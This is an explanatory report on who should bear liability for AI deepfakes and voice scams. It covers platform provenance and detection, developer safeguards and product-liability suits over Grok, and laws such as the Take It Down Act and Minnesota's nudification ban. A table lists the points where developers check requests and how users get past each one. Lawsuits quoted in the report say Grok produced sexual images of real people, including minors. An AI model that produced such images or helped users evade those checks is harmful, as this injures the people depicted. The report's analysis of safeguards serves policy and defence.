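A fingerprint does the same job without adding anything to the picture. The generator calculates a short summary of the picture's appearance and stores it with the record. The platform calculates the same kind of summary from the screenshot and searches for the closest match. C2PA warns that people can remove or forge watermarks and that fingerprint matches are only probable. Even a correct match can't restore the original hash check, since the screenshot is a different file, so the platform can't be sure that nobody has altered the picture.

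### Watermarks, detectors and image matching

A simple watermark is a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each color value in the picture. The generator adds the pattern to the picture, changing each value by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, which nobody can see. To look for the mark, software subtracts the picture's average color value from every value, multiplies each result by the matching entry in the secret pattern and averages the products. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative products nearly cancel. For the 786,432 values in the girl's holiday photo, with a typical spread of 50, the average would usually be within about 0.1 of zero. In a marked copy, it would be close to 1. Cropping or resizing can misalign the pattern, so newer systems such as Google's SynthID use two neural networks trained together, one to hide the mark and the other to find it after such changes.

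A platform can use a detector to identify AI-made pictures without cooperation from the developers of the tools that made them. The detector's developer trains a model on many real and AI-made pictures to tell them apart, often from traces too faint for people to notice. The detector gives each picture a score, and the platform chooses the score at which it will act. When AI-made pictures are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can wrongly flag many real ones. Suppose 1% of a million uploads are AI-made, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the real ones. It would flag 9,000 AI-made pictures and 49,500 real ones, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong. Accuracy also tends to fall on pictures from generators that weren't represented in the training data. A detector can't determine from a picture whether the person in it consented.

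Once somebody has identified a harmful picture, platforms can use matching software to find copies of it. The software calculates a fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture, whereas C2PA's hash changes completely. PDQ, which Meta released for general use, shrinks the picture, measures its broad patterns of light and dark, and turns them into 256 ones and zeros. Two pictures usually count as a match if no more than 31 of the 256 differ. A platform can compare every upload with a list of fingerprints without keeping the pictures themselves. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a service for people whose sexual images date from before they turned 18. It calculates the fingerprint on the person's own device, so they don't have to send the picture to anybody. Matching cannot recognize a new fake, though, and a large enough alteration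 will defeat it.

### Laws on marking and displaying

A platform can show a provenance record or read a watermark only if a generator put it there. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 both address this, but they divide the work differently. California extended its law to platforms in 2025.

| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Companies that provide generative AI systems | Mark output so that software can identify it as AI-made | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
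| EU, Article 50 | People and organizations that use AI professionally | Tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial | August 2, 2026 |
| California | Makers of generators with over 1 million monthly users | Add a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one and provide a free tool to check for them | August 2, 2026 |
| California | Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Read provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it | January 1, 2027 |

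The December date in the EU law comes from an amendment that gave providers of older systems four extra months to add the marks. Whoever uses a system to make a deepfake has a separate duty to disclose it visibly. An advertising agency that published a fake video of an actor would have to tell viewers it was fake, but the classmate would not, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. A scammer would also have to disclose the fake, but won't. Article 50 does not require platforms to look for the marks or show them, though the EU's Digital Services Act lists labels on deepfakes among the measures that the largest platforms may need to take.

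California's law gives the display duty directly to platforms. If the image generator in the scam example attached a record and the record survived, a large social network would have to let users see it. The network would not have to run a detector on pictures without a record, so an ad made with a tool that adds no marks could appear without a label. Both laws work best against people who use mainstream tools and don't try to hide that they did.

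### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give everyone a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of their own voice and likeness. The right would cover a singer's cloned voice as well as a private person's face, with exceptions for uses such as news reporting, commentary and parody. A person could sue whoever made an unauthorized replica available to the public, as well as companies whose products are primarily designed to make such replicas. Makers of general-purpose generators would mostly not face the second kind of suit.

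The bill would protect platforms from liability for what users upload if they followed a set procedure. After receiving a proper notice, a platform would have to remove the replica as soon as was technically and practically feasible. Many platforms would also have to use digital fingerprints to find other copies and keep them from being uploaded again. A platform that ignored the notice could owe damages. The bill would avoid Section 230 by classifying the right it creates as intellectual property, which Section 230's liability shield does not cover. It goes further than the Take It Down Act, an existing federal law on removing intimate images, because it would apply to non-sexual fakes and let the person depicted sue for money.

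The bill's sponsors reintroduced it in both houses in April 2025, with YouTube among its supporters. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that platforms would install filters to avoid liability, and that filters cannot reliably tell a replica from a parody.

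### The objection about general monitoring

The objection to filters applies to most duties on platforms. To find every fake, a platform would have to inspect every post and private message. It would make mistakes, and a platform that faces damages for missing a fake but no penalty for removing a lawful picture will remove too much. EU law prohibits governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users' content. Marwick, who supports stronger duties against scams, told Hendrix that she has mixed feelings about a broad "duty of care" for young people, because a vague definition of harm could be used to remove ideas that some people dislike.

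Schiffrin and Stiglitz, writing in The Point, are not persuaded by the objection that there is too much content to check. They argue that a platform's profits grow with its size, and that even large spending on prevention would reduce those profits only slightly. Their reply answers the complaint about cost but not the concerns about privacy and mistakes, because even a rich platform would have to inspect private messages and would misjudge some of them.

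A better reply is to give platforms narrower duties. Advertising is the easiest place to do this, because the platform has a paying customer and can check an ad before anyone sees it. Matching is also limited, because the software scans every upload but looks only for pictures that somebody has already identified. At the Institute of Global Politics event, the speaker who cited Meta's revenue estimate also said that Meta sometimes removed one version of a scam ad while nearly identical versions kept running. Meta could catch many of those copies by matching them to the ad it had removed, without making a new judgment.

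The EU's highest court has accepted some narrow duties of this kind. In 2019 it allowed a national court to order Facebook to remove posts identical to one already found illegal, and equivalent posts that Facebook could identify without making its own assessment. In December 2025 it went further in a case against Russmedia, the owner of a Romanian classified-ads site. Someone had posted an ad that falsely said a woman was offering sexual services and included her photos and phone number. The site removed the ad within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that data protection law required the operator to identify ads containing such sensitive information before publishing them, and to check that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's consent.

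The objection would again apply in full if that duty were extended from classified ads to every post on a social network. When the classmate first uploads his picture, the platform has no fingerprint to match it against, and the nudifier probably won't have added a watermark. The platform would have to scan every picture for nudity, estimate whether each one is fake and then find out whether the person in it agreed. If he sends it through an encrypted chat, the platform cannot see it unless it scans pictures on users' phones before they are sent.

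## The case for putting the duty on model developers

When the classmate uploads his fake, the platform has to work out whether the picture is real and whether the girl agreed to it. The operator of the app that made the picture can tell it is fake, because the app received a photo of her clothed and an instruction to undress her. The operator could also have refused the request before any fake existed. Those who would put the duty on developers start from these two advantages.

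### Safeguards and where each acts

A developer can start protecting against misuse before training, by removing sexual pictures from the data so that the model has few examples of nudity to learn from. OpenAI and Google both do this, according to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. Filtering makes the model worse at generating all nudes, including lawful ones, so a developer that wants to offer adult content has to rely on later safeguards. Before release, a developer can also pay outside experts to try to defeat its safeguards (red teaming) and then fix the weaknesses they find.

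Once the tool is running on the developer's own servers, software can check each request at several points.

| Point | What the software does | How a user may get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Written request | Looks for words that ask for nudity or name a real person | Uses harmless-sounding words |
| Uploaded photo | Looks for a real face, a child or a known person | Describes the person in words instead |
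| Finished picture | Looks for nudity or a real person's likeness before showing it | Asks for something humiliating that isn't nude |
| After delivery | Keeps a log and marks the file | Gives false details or removes the mark |

Developers can also make the model itself refuse requests. They train it on examples of requests to decline and give it a system prompt, written instructions that accompany every request. xAI publishes the system prompt for Grok. Berger Montague quotes a passage telling the model that, unless instructions outside its core policies state otherwise, "you have no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". It says that separate safety instructions prohibited sexual material involving children but did not mention deepfakes of women.

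Neither a nude nor a photo of a real person is necessarily unlawful, so an operator has to check for both to block sexual edits of real people. The software can block any edit where the upload contains a real face and the output contains nudity, without identifying the person. An operator that wants to let adults edit their own pictures can ask for a live selfie and compare it with the upload. But nudity may be too narrow a test. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes a suit by the founder of MuslimGirl.com, who alleges that Grok produced images of her in lingerie and others that removed her hijab. A check for bare skin would probably miss a picture that only uncovered her hair.

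Voice-cloning services can check consent more directly. The service displays a randomly chosen sentence, the speaker reads it aloud, and software compares that recording with the samples the user wants to clone. A scammer who has only a clip from someone's social media account can't supply a matching recording, unless he first clones the voice with a tool that lacks this check.

Several imperfect checks can work well together, but not against a persistent user. Suppose that, on its own, the check on written requests would stop 80% of attempts at a sexual deepfake, the upload check 70%, and the output check 90%. If the checks fail independently, 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6% of attempts succeed. A user who makes 100 such attempts still has about a 45% chance of getting at least one picture. The operator therefore needs to require accounts, so that it can notice repeated refusals and close the account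 responsible.

### A missing safeguard as a design defect

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues want courts to make developers add safeguards by treating a tool without them as a defective product. They compare a developer that does nothing to a company that sells children a handgun without a safety catch. Their argument begins with a 2019 article by the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, which considered lawsuits against the people who make deepfakes and the platforms that spread them. Victims often can't identify the makers, and makers who are teenagers usually have no money to pay a judgment. Section 230 is an obstacle to suing platforms. Developers have money, profit from their tools and know how people misuse them. They can also change a tool for every user at once.

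American courts developed modern product liability in the 1960s and 1970s, largely without legislation, so Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues think judges can extend it to AI without waiting for Congress. The law recognizes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a mistake in making a particular item, such as a cracked bottle. A warning defect is a failure to tell buyers about a danger. A design defect makes every item dangerous, even when it is made exactly as planned. A tool that digitally undresses people on request is working as planned, so their argument relies on design defect.

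Courts often identify a design defect with the risk-utility test, under which a product is defective if it lacks a cost-effective safety measure. As a formula, a safeguard is cost-effective if

*c* + *u* < (*n*₀ − *n*₁)*h*

Here *c* is what the safeguard costs the company each year, and *u* is the value that lawful users lose because of it. The number of harmful fakes per year is *n*₀ without the safeguard and *n*₁ with it, and *h* is the average harm from one fake. This applies the economists' comparison of precaution and harm, described earlier, to a single safeguard.

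Courts seldom have such numbers. They weigh how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product. In many states the plaintiff must identify the safer design. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Competitors' safeguards are evidence that a safer design was feasible, which helps explain why Berger Montague describes OpenAI's and Google's safeguards in detail.

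### Traceability and non-identifiability

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would require traceability in any tool that can make sexual images, so that someone can link a fake to the person who made it. A watermark showing only that AI made the picture wouldn't be enough. The developer would also have to record something that identifies the user, such as a registered account or an internet address. Synthesia, a company that makes videos of AI presenters, already keeps a record of every video. After people used its tool for misinformation, it added a watermark showing where and how each video was made.

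Traceability reduces privacy, and some people have good reasons to create pictures anonymously. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would therefore let developers limit it to pictures of real people. They see no reason to identify someone who asks for a picture of, for example, an avocado-shaped armchair.

Non-identifiability means that sexual output doesn't show a recognizable real person. One suggestion is to let a tool create sexual images from written prompts but not from uploaded photos or videos. This would protect the girl in the example, whom no model could draw from her name alone. It would do less for celebrities, whose faces models learn in training. Berger Montague says that in August 2025 Grok gave a reporter topless videos of Taylor Swift, although the prompt hadn't asked for nudity. For famous people, a developer would also have to block names and check the output for their faces.

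The article is not entirely clear about whether a tool needs both features. In one place it says that sexual output should be traceable, should not show an identifiable person, "or possibly both". Elsewhere it describes the expected result as sexual images that are traceable and show nobody identifiable. The difference matters to victims because, if traceability alone were enough, a developer could lawfully let the classmate make the picture as long as it recorded his name. The fake would still exist, even though the girl would know who made it.

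### Who can sue, and for what

A plaintiff also has to show that the company owed her a duty of care. Courts once limited this duty mainly to people who had bought the product. Most now extend it to anyone the company could foresee its product harming, including bystanders. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that sexual deepfakes are now so common that no developer can call their victims unforeseeable. They cite FTC commissioners who wanted liability to reach "the upstream actors best positioned to halt unlawful use of their tools". They even suggest that a court might let some users sue. A child who finds a loaded gun and shoots a friend also suffers, and a teenager who makes a deepfake could likewise claim that the developer gave him a tool too dangerous for someone his age.

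Victims could seek either compensation for their harm or the company's profits. Suppose the girl can prove losses of $15,000, mostly for therapy, while the operator saved $600,000 by leaving out the safeguards and made a total profit of $4 million from the app. A court could count only the $600,000 in savings as the wrongful gain, or it could treat all profits from an unsafe product as tainted and count the full $4 million. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues describe surrender of profits as an extreme remedy but think it may be justified here, because companies will continue any harmful practice that remains profitable. They do not explain how several victims would divide the same profits. A class action, in which one case decides the claims of many people, could handle this.

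A developer that built in the safeguards would be effectively protected from liability, even if somebody got around them and harmed someone. This gives companies a clear target, but it moves the proposal away from strict liability and towards negligence. If the app had good safeguards and the classmate got past them on his sixtieth attempt, the girl could recover nothing from its operator. The operator would also have little financial reason to do more than the standard required, even after users had learned to get around the safeguards.

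### The test applied to a school case

Suppose the classmate used a free photo editor that requires no account. It took the girl's holiday photo and an instruction to undress her, and returned a nude with no watermark. Most people use the editor for ordinary pictures, but about 500 times a year somebody uses it to make a sexual deepfake. If each deepfake causes an average of $20,000 in harm, the total is $10 million a year.

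User accounts and checks on uploads and outputs would cost the operator $600,000 a year. Lawful users would lose another $1.4 million from mistaken refusals and reduced privacy. If the safeguards prevented 70% of the fakes, they would avoid $7 million of harm for $2 million, so the editor would be defective without them. They would be worth their cost if they prevented more than 20% of the fakes. The test does not require every possible precaution. If human reviewers cost another $3 million and stopped a further 10% of the fakes, avoiding $1 million of harm, the operator could leave them out.

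As in the earlier cost comparison, the result changes if most offenders switch apps. If 80% of those refused did so, the safeguards would prevent only 14% of the fakes, worth $1.4 million, and would cost society more than they saved. A court might still find the editor defective, because tort law does not usually excuse a company just because someone else was ready to cause the same harm. That seems fair to the girl, whose injury came from this editor. But victims could keep winning cases without the number of fakes falling much.

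Traceability might add little to her case, because classmates often know who spread a picture and sometimes who made it. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues mention a boy who asked to follow a girl's private Instagram account, copied her pictures, turned them into sexual images and shared them in a Snapchat group. The request helped identify him, and he was later sued. A log would matter more to someone who found an anonymous fake of herself on a public site.

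### Small obstacles and casual offenders

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues do not expect safeguards to stop determined offenders. They rely on "friction", legal scholars' term for small obstacles that discourage an act without making it impossible. Many teenagers make a sexual deepfake because it is easy and they haven't thought about the consequences. An account requirement, a refusal or a warning that the picture carries their details might be enough to stop them. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues hope that if fakes became less common, teenagers might again see making one as clearly wrong rather than something everybody does. They present friction as a way to limit the damage until legislatures act.

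PhotoGuard, the cloaking tool described earlier, was also meant to discourage casual offenders. But owners have to cloak each photo, whereas a developer can add an obstacle once for all its users. Traceability may discourage people even when the police would never investigate, because a teenager may fear exposure at school more than a lawsuit. It can work only if the app tells him, before he makes the picture, that it can be traced.

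The obstacle to an offender is the effort required by the easiest tool they can find. If a mainstream app raises the effort from one minute to an hour, but a web search turns up a nudifier in five minutes, the obstacle is five minutes. That may still be enough to deter somebody acting on a whim. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues predict that the extra effort would deter "the vast majority of users", but they cite scholarship on friction in general, not measurements of people who make deepfakes.

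### Objections and replies

A developer's lawyer would argue that the classmate chose to humiliate the girl and that his choice breaks the chain of causation. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues reply that somebody who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is liable when a child fires it. The comparison works well for a nudifier, whose main use is harmful, but less well for a general photo editor, which millions of people use lawfully. Gun law is also less favorable to plaintiffs than the example suggests, because in 2005 Congress protected gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products, including many claims about design.

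Congress has passed no such law for AI developers, but developers can try to use Section 230 as a defense. Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, says it is unsettled whether a generative model creates content or only hosts what other people supply. One recent decision, *Bouck v. Meta*, helps plaintiffs. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter explain that the court found it plausible that ads produced with Meta's AI tool were Meta's own creation, a conclusion they call unprecedented. The court's reasoning covered text and images that the tool had chosen without an explicit request from the scammers. The classmate explicitly asked for a nude, so a developer could try to distinguish his case. The girl's lawyer could answer that the classmate supplied neither the body in the picture nor any of its detail.

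Another difficulty is that courts in product liability cases usually compensate emotional harm only when it results from a physical injury, and a deepfake causes none. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that this rule exists mainly to limit the number of plaintiffs. Otherwise, almost anyone upset by a product could sue. Sexual deepfakes don't raise this problem because only the people shown in them would qualify. This is a good reason for courts to make an exception, but they would have to accept it before most victims could recover anything under product liability.

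Software may not count as a product under product liability law. An influential American summary of that law, published in 1998, defines a product as "tangible personal property", which fits an image model poorly. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues point to newer rulings involving apps. A Florida state court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2022. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a mother who blamed the app for her son's suicide. In *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, the Center for Humane Technology, which supported the mother's case, welcomed the judge's refusal to dismiss most of her claims. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The case also concerned harm to a user of the app, not to a bystander.

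Political deepfakes fit the theory poorly. A fake of a candidate may mainly harm voters or trust in elections, and no particular voter has an obvious right to sue. Free-speech law also strongly protects political expression. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues concede that courts may not recognize a duty here, but they expect an indirect benefit. A developer that marks pictures of real people to avoid liability for sexual deepfakes would make many political fakes easier to recognize too. The benefit would be smaller if it marked only sexual pictures.

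Their replies on open code are the least convincing. They suggest that a developer could escape liability if somebody else removed its safeguards, and that person might be liable instead. Alternatively, the developer could satisfy its duty by releasing the code under a license that prohibits removing the safeguards. A victim would then have to find a programmer who may be anonymous and in another country. They add that the skill needed to alter code is itself an obstacle. But that obstacle disappears once one skilled person removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and shares the result with everybody else.

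### Removal duties already in force

The article's case for developers depends partly on ruling out platforms. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues call platform liability "a legal impossibility" unless Congress repeals or fundamentally changes Section 230. But Congress left Section 230 in place when it imposed a new federal duty on platforms in May 2025 through the Take It Down Act. According to the legal guide Recording Law, platforms must remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a victim's notice, and they had to comply by May 19, 2026. The FTC enforces this duty, but the act does not let victims sue platforms for damages.

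States have less freedom to regulate platforms. Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* reports that a federal judge found that Section 230 blocked a California law requiring platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours. Plaintiffs have had more success challenging a platform's design than challenging what users post. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* describes a Los Angeles case in which the judge let claims about design features such as infinite scrolling go to a jury.

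"Impossible" is therefore too strong. Section 230 still makes it very hard to win damages from an American platform for hosting someone else's fake, which is the kind of liability the article mainly considers. But the statute does not prevent federal removal duties, and it does not apply in Europe.

### Sharkey's framework and the EU directive

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues present their proposal as new for deepfakes, but others have considered similar ideas. *Deepfake Torts* (Kadri and West, 2025) discusses liability for entities that enable people to create and circulate deepfakes. Catherine Sharkey argued in a 2024 article that product liability fits AI in general. In her view, developers are in the best position to learn about their models' defects, which makes them the cheapest cost avoiders. She bases her approach on medical products, which regulators approve before sale. Later lawsuits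 uncover dangers the regulators missed, and the regulators can then address them.

Her work does not always favor suing developers instead of platforms. The 2022 article that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite for the cost argument is about online platforms such as Amazon. The same reasoning can support suing Meta over a scam ad or an app's operator over a nude, depending on who could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

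The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The legal-requirement test could help victims of nudifiers, which the EU banned from December 2. The classmate's choice would not remove the company's liability under the directive, which still applies when a defect and another person's act together cause the damage.

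A claim could still fail because of the type of injury. The directive covers medically recognized damage to psychological health, but not an invasion of privacy by itself. The girl could have a claim if she developed a diagnosed anxiety disorder, but if she was only humiliated and angry, she would need to rely on another law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied as part of a business.

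### The court record in 2026

American courts began receiving deepfake cases of this kind in January 2026, after users made large numbers of sexual images of real people with Grok. Fortune (2026) reports that Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued his company xAI over such images. Her claims closely match the theory. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) reports that they include defective design, negligence and unjust enrichment, which is the basis for demanding profits. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that she broke the terms of service by suing in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

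The class action that Berger Montague filed the same month makes eleven kinds of claim, including product liability and public nuisance, according to Tech Policy Press. By the summer it had four named plaintiffs. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* explains that three of them used X, whose terms direct users to sue in northern Texas. xAI argued that they had accepted the terms by clicking "Got it" and continuing to use their accounts. In September the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, but he did not decide whether Grok was defective.

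The fourth plaintiff's case shows most clearly what a duty on developers could add. She alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child. He did not share the images on X, so a duty to remove posts there would not have helped her. Grok could have prevented the images by refusing to make them. She is also the kind of bystander the theory is meant to protect, since nobody claims that she had an X account or agreed to its terms.

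*US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identifies a suit filed in March by three Tennessee teenagers as a possible test of Section 230. The case resembles the school example. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) say that the offender, whom police have since arrested, used the teenagers' real photos. Another proposed class action alleges that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images the model produces, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that is true, an image that gets past the output check could make later models worse.

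On November 23, Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits over the images. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states accuse SpaceX, which now owns xAI, of misleading people about Grok's safety. Oregon's attorney general also said the company "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards". The claim that SpaceX misled the public may be easier to prove than a design defect, because it depends on what the company told consumers and not on whether software is a product.

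A Minnesota law against AI "nudification" changed Grok in the state while the parties to the January lawsuits were still arguing about which court should hear them. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues had preferred lawsuits because they expected legislation to come too late. xAI challenged the Minnesota law as unconstitutional, and on September 4 a federal judge declined to suspend it while the case continues. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had made the change before the ruling.

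## The case for holding only the wrongdoer liable

One of xAI's arguments against the Minnesota law is that existing laws already punish people who make or spread sexual deepfakes, so the state doesn't need to restrict the software. Many people with no stake in xAI share this view and would hold the wrongdoer liable and leave general-purpose tools and hosting services alone.

In *The Deepfake Challenge*, a policy paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Ball distinguishes advance rules from liability after the act. Advance rules require developers, platforms and related firms to keep deceptive AI content from spreading. Liability after the act falls on users who have spread a particular kind of fake, such as a nonconsensual sexual image or a false video of a candidate. Ball prefers liability because courts then deal with a demonstrated harm. He argues that advance rules can create an illusion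 of safety by demanding the technically impossible, or can tie companies to today's technology. He doesn't expect any law to get rid of malicious fakes.

This reasoning works well against requiring companies to catch every kind of deception, which no software can do, but less well against banning apps from undressing people in images, because the operator can recognize such a request.

Civil-liberties groups often reach a similar conclusion out of concern for free speech. According to Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*, Jason Kelley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the Take It Down Act and urged lawmakers to strengthen and enforce existing legal protections instead.

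### Intent, lawful uses and the cost of caution

The moral argument is that the wrongdoer intends the harm, while the developer of a general image editor chooses neither the victims nor the audience. Kauer, in *Government AI regulation could censor protected speech online*, an article for the free-speech group FIRE, recounts a case that helped inspire the Take It Down Act. A boy at a Texas high school took pictures of 14-year-old Elliston Berry from her social media and used AI to make fake nudes of her. He did the same to seven other girls and shared the images on Snapchat. He chose the girls, and he decided to show the pictures to people who knew them.

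Software that changes the clothes in a photo has many lawful uses, including in online shops and costume design. The US Supreme Court relied on a similar point in 1984, when it refused to hold Sony liable for copyright infringement for selling video recorders. People could use them to copy films illegally, but they also had substantial lawful uses. This argument is much weaker for nudifiers.

Heavy penalties can also lead companies to block too much. Suppose an editing service earns 2 cents per edit and owes $500,000, the maximum under the Minnesota law, for each sexual deepfake that gets past its checks. If that happens once in 25 million edits, the expected penalty is 2 cents per edit, as much as the service earns. The service would be wise to refuse beach photos, medical pictures and other borderline images.

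In the earlier photo-editor example, the average fake caused $20,000 of harm, so this penalty is 25 times the harm. Economists would consider it justified if the authorities discovered only one violation in 25, because a company's expected payment would then equal the harm it caused. If the authorities discovered most violations, the company would pay far too much and would therefore block too much.

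Compliance costs also favor large companies. If accounts and image checks cost $600,000 a year, a service with 30 million users pays 2 cents per user, while one with 30,000 users pays $20. The actual gap may be smaller, because costs rise somewhat as a service grows and a small company can buy checks from a supplier. But a law that only the largest companies can afford to obey would leave users with fewer tools to choose from.

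### Claims against the people who make or share fakes

American law already gives prosecutors and victims considerable means to pursue wrongdoers. Besides requiring platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, the Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such an image of an identifiable person, including an AI-made one. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. An Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026 appears to have been the first person convicted under the act, almost a year after it took effect.

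States have added their own laws, which differ on whether a fake has to deceive anybody. According to Rothman, Pennsylvania makes it a crime to produce a forged likeness without consent if it is likely to pass as genuine. California lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue even if no viewer would be fooled. Older fraud laws apply to scammers whatever technology they use. Holding only the wrongdoer liable does little for an artist whose style somebody imitates, since the imitator has often broken no law.

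The emphasis on intent is partly a constitutional requirement. Rothman cites a 2023 Supreme Court decision that a state can't punish someone for making threats unless they were at least reckless. Texas's highest criminal court has similarly read the state's intimate-image law to cover only people who knew the victim hadn't consented or were reckless about it.

Punishing individuals can still threaten free speech. Techdirt's *Oh My God, TAKE IT DOWN Kills Parody* asks whether the federal crime might cover a *South Park* episode that showed a naked Donald Trump, because the show also put the scene on YouTube. A conviction seems unlikely, since the criminal provisions exempt matters of public concern, but the risk of prosecution might still deter a less famous satirist.

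A larger gap concerns people who make fakes and keep them. At a Minnesota hearing in February 2026, three women testified that a man they knew had made pornographic images of them and dozens of others. One of the three, Molly Kelly, stopped going to work because she didn't know where the pictures were. Under a law that punishes only sharing, a man who keeps such pictures on his computer commits no offense, and his victims may never be able to prove that he shared them. One bill in the Minnesota Legislature would make nudifying another person's image a crime in itself.

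In September 2024, South Korea's parliament raised the maximum sentence for making or spreading a sexual deepfake to seven years. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker meant to share it, and people who knowingly possess or watch one can go to prison for up to three years. Police recorded about 1,200 cases in 2024 and caught 682 suspects, which shows that police can catch offenders. But 548 of the suspects were teenagers, and about 100 were under 14, too young for criminal punishment.

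### Offenders who are anonymous or have no money

Liability deters people only if they expect to be caught and have something to lose. For a civil claim, an offender's expected cost is roughly

*q* × min(*D*, *A*)

where *q* is the chance that the victim identifies him and wins, *D* is the damages the court awards and *A* is everything he owns. If the classmate from the earlier example has a 40% chance of losing a $100,000 case, his expected cost ought to be $40,000. If he owns $400, it is $160. Raising the damages to $1 million would change nothing for him, and the girl would collect less than her lawyer's fee. Economists call such a person judgment-proof.

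Criminal law partly solves the problem of wrongdoers who can't pay, because they can still be imprisoned, but it doesn't solve the problem of identifying them. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites legislative testimony that more than half of victims don't know who the perpetrator is, and adds that a criminal penalty requires an identifiable offender within the state's jurisdiction. A scammer on another continent who clones a voice may be neither identifiable nor within that jurisdiction.

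Supporters of liability for the wrongdoer alone reply that tracing can improve, and evidence supports this. Telegram long ignored South Korean police but began giving them data on suspects in late 2024, which helped police arrest the leader of a group that had abused more than 200 people, partly with sexual deepfakes. Developers' records can also identify users. The Attorney General's memorandum quotes xAI's figures for 2026: more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, 50,000 suspended accounts and 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 290 reports. The true success rate may be higher, because several reports can concern one person and many investigations take longer than a year.

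xAI has also begun suing users who it alleges got around Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of people without their consent, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). These cases will show whether a company with good lawyers and complete records can do what most victims can't.

But better tracing usually requires somebody other than the wrongdoer to keep records. An app that requires no account can't help the police find its user. A legislature that relies on punishing offenders therefore has to require developers or platforms to keep logs, or hope they do so voluntarily. Keeping logs is a much lighter duty than preventing every fake, but requiring it is still an advance rule of the kind Ball wants to avoid. And nobody keeps a log when an offender runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

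### Minnesota's ban on nudification technology

Minnesota chose almost the opposite of punishing only the wrongdoer. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting a user access, download or use it to "nudify" an image or video, or from doing this on a user's behalf. It also bans anyone from advertising such a service. The law does not penalize the user who makes the picture, so the classmate would owe nothing under it.

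An image counts as nudified if it meets two conditions:

1. It shows an intimate part that did not appear in the original image of an identifiable person.
2. It is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

The law uses the definition of "intimate part" from the state's law on sexual crimes, which covers the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. It exempts services that require a user's "technical skill", defined as a substantial use of a human creator's own technological or artistic skill and judgment. A traditional photo-editing program would probably be exempt, while an app that needs only a typed sentence would not.

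The person depicted can sue for punitive damages, legal fees and up to three times her actual losses, including mental suffering. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the money goes to organizations that help crime victims. The law does not change Section 230, so a service could still raise it as a defense.

MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes the law as a shift from prohibiting harmful conduct to targeting the technologies behind it. The House passed it 132–1 and the Senate 65–0, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Jess Hanson, who wrote the House bill, had argued at the February hearing that nearly every app store offered these tools and that both predators and children could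 easily get them.

### xAI's First Amendment complaint

xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. It accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes without consent, and notes that its own terms prohibit them. Its objection is that the law also covers a great deal of speech that the First Amendment protects.

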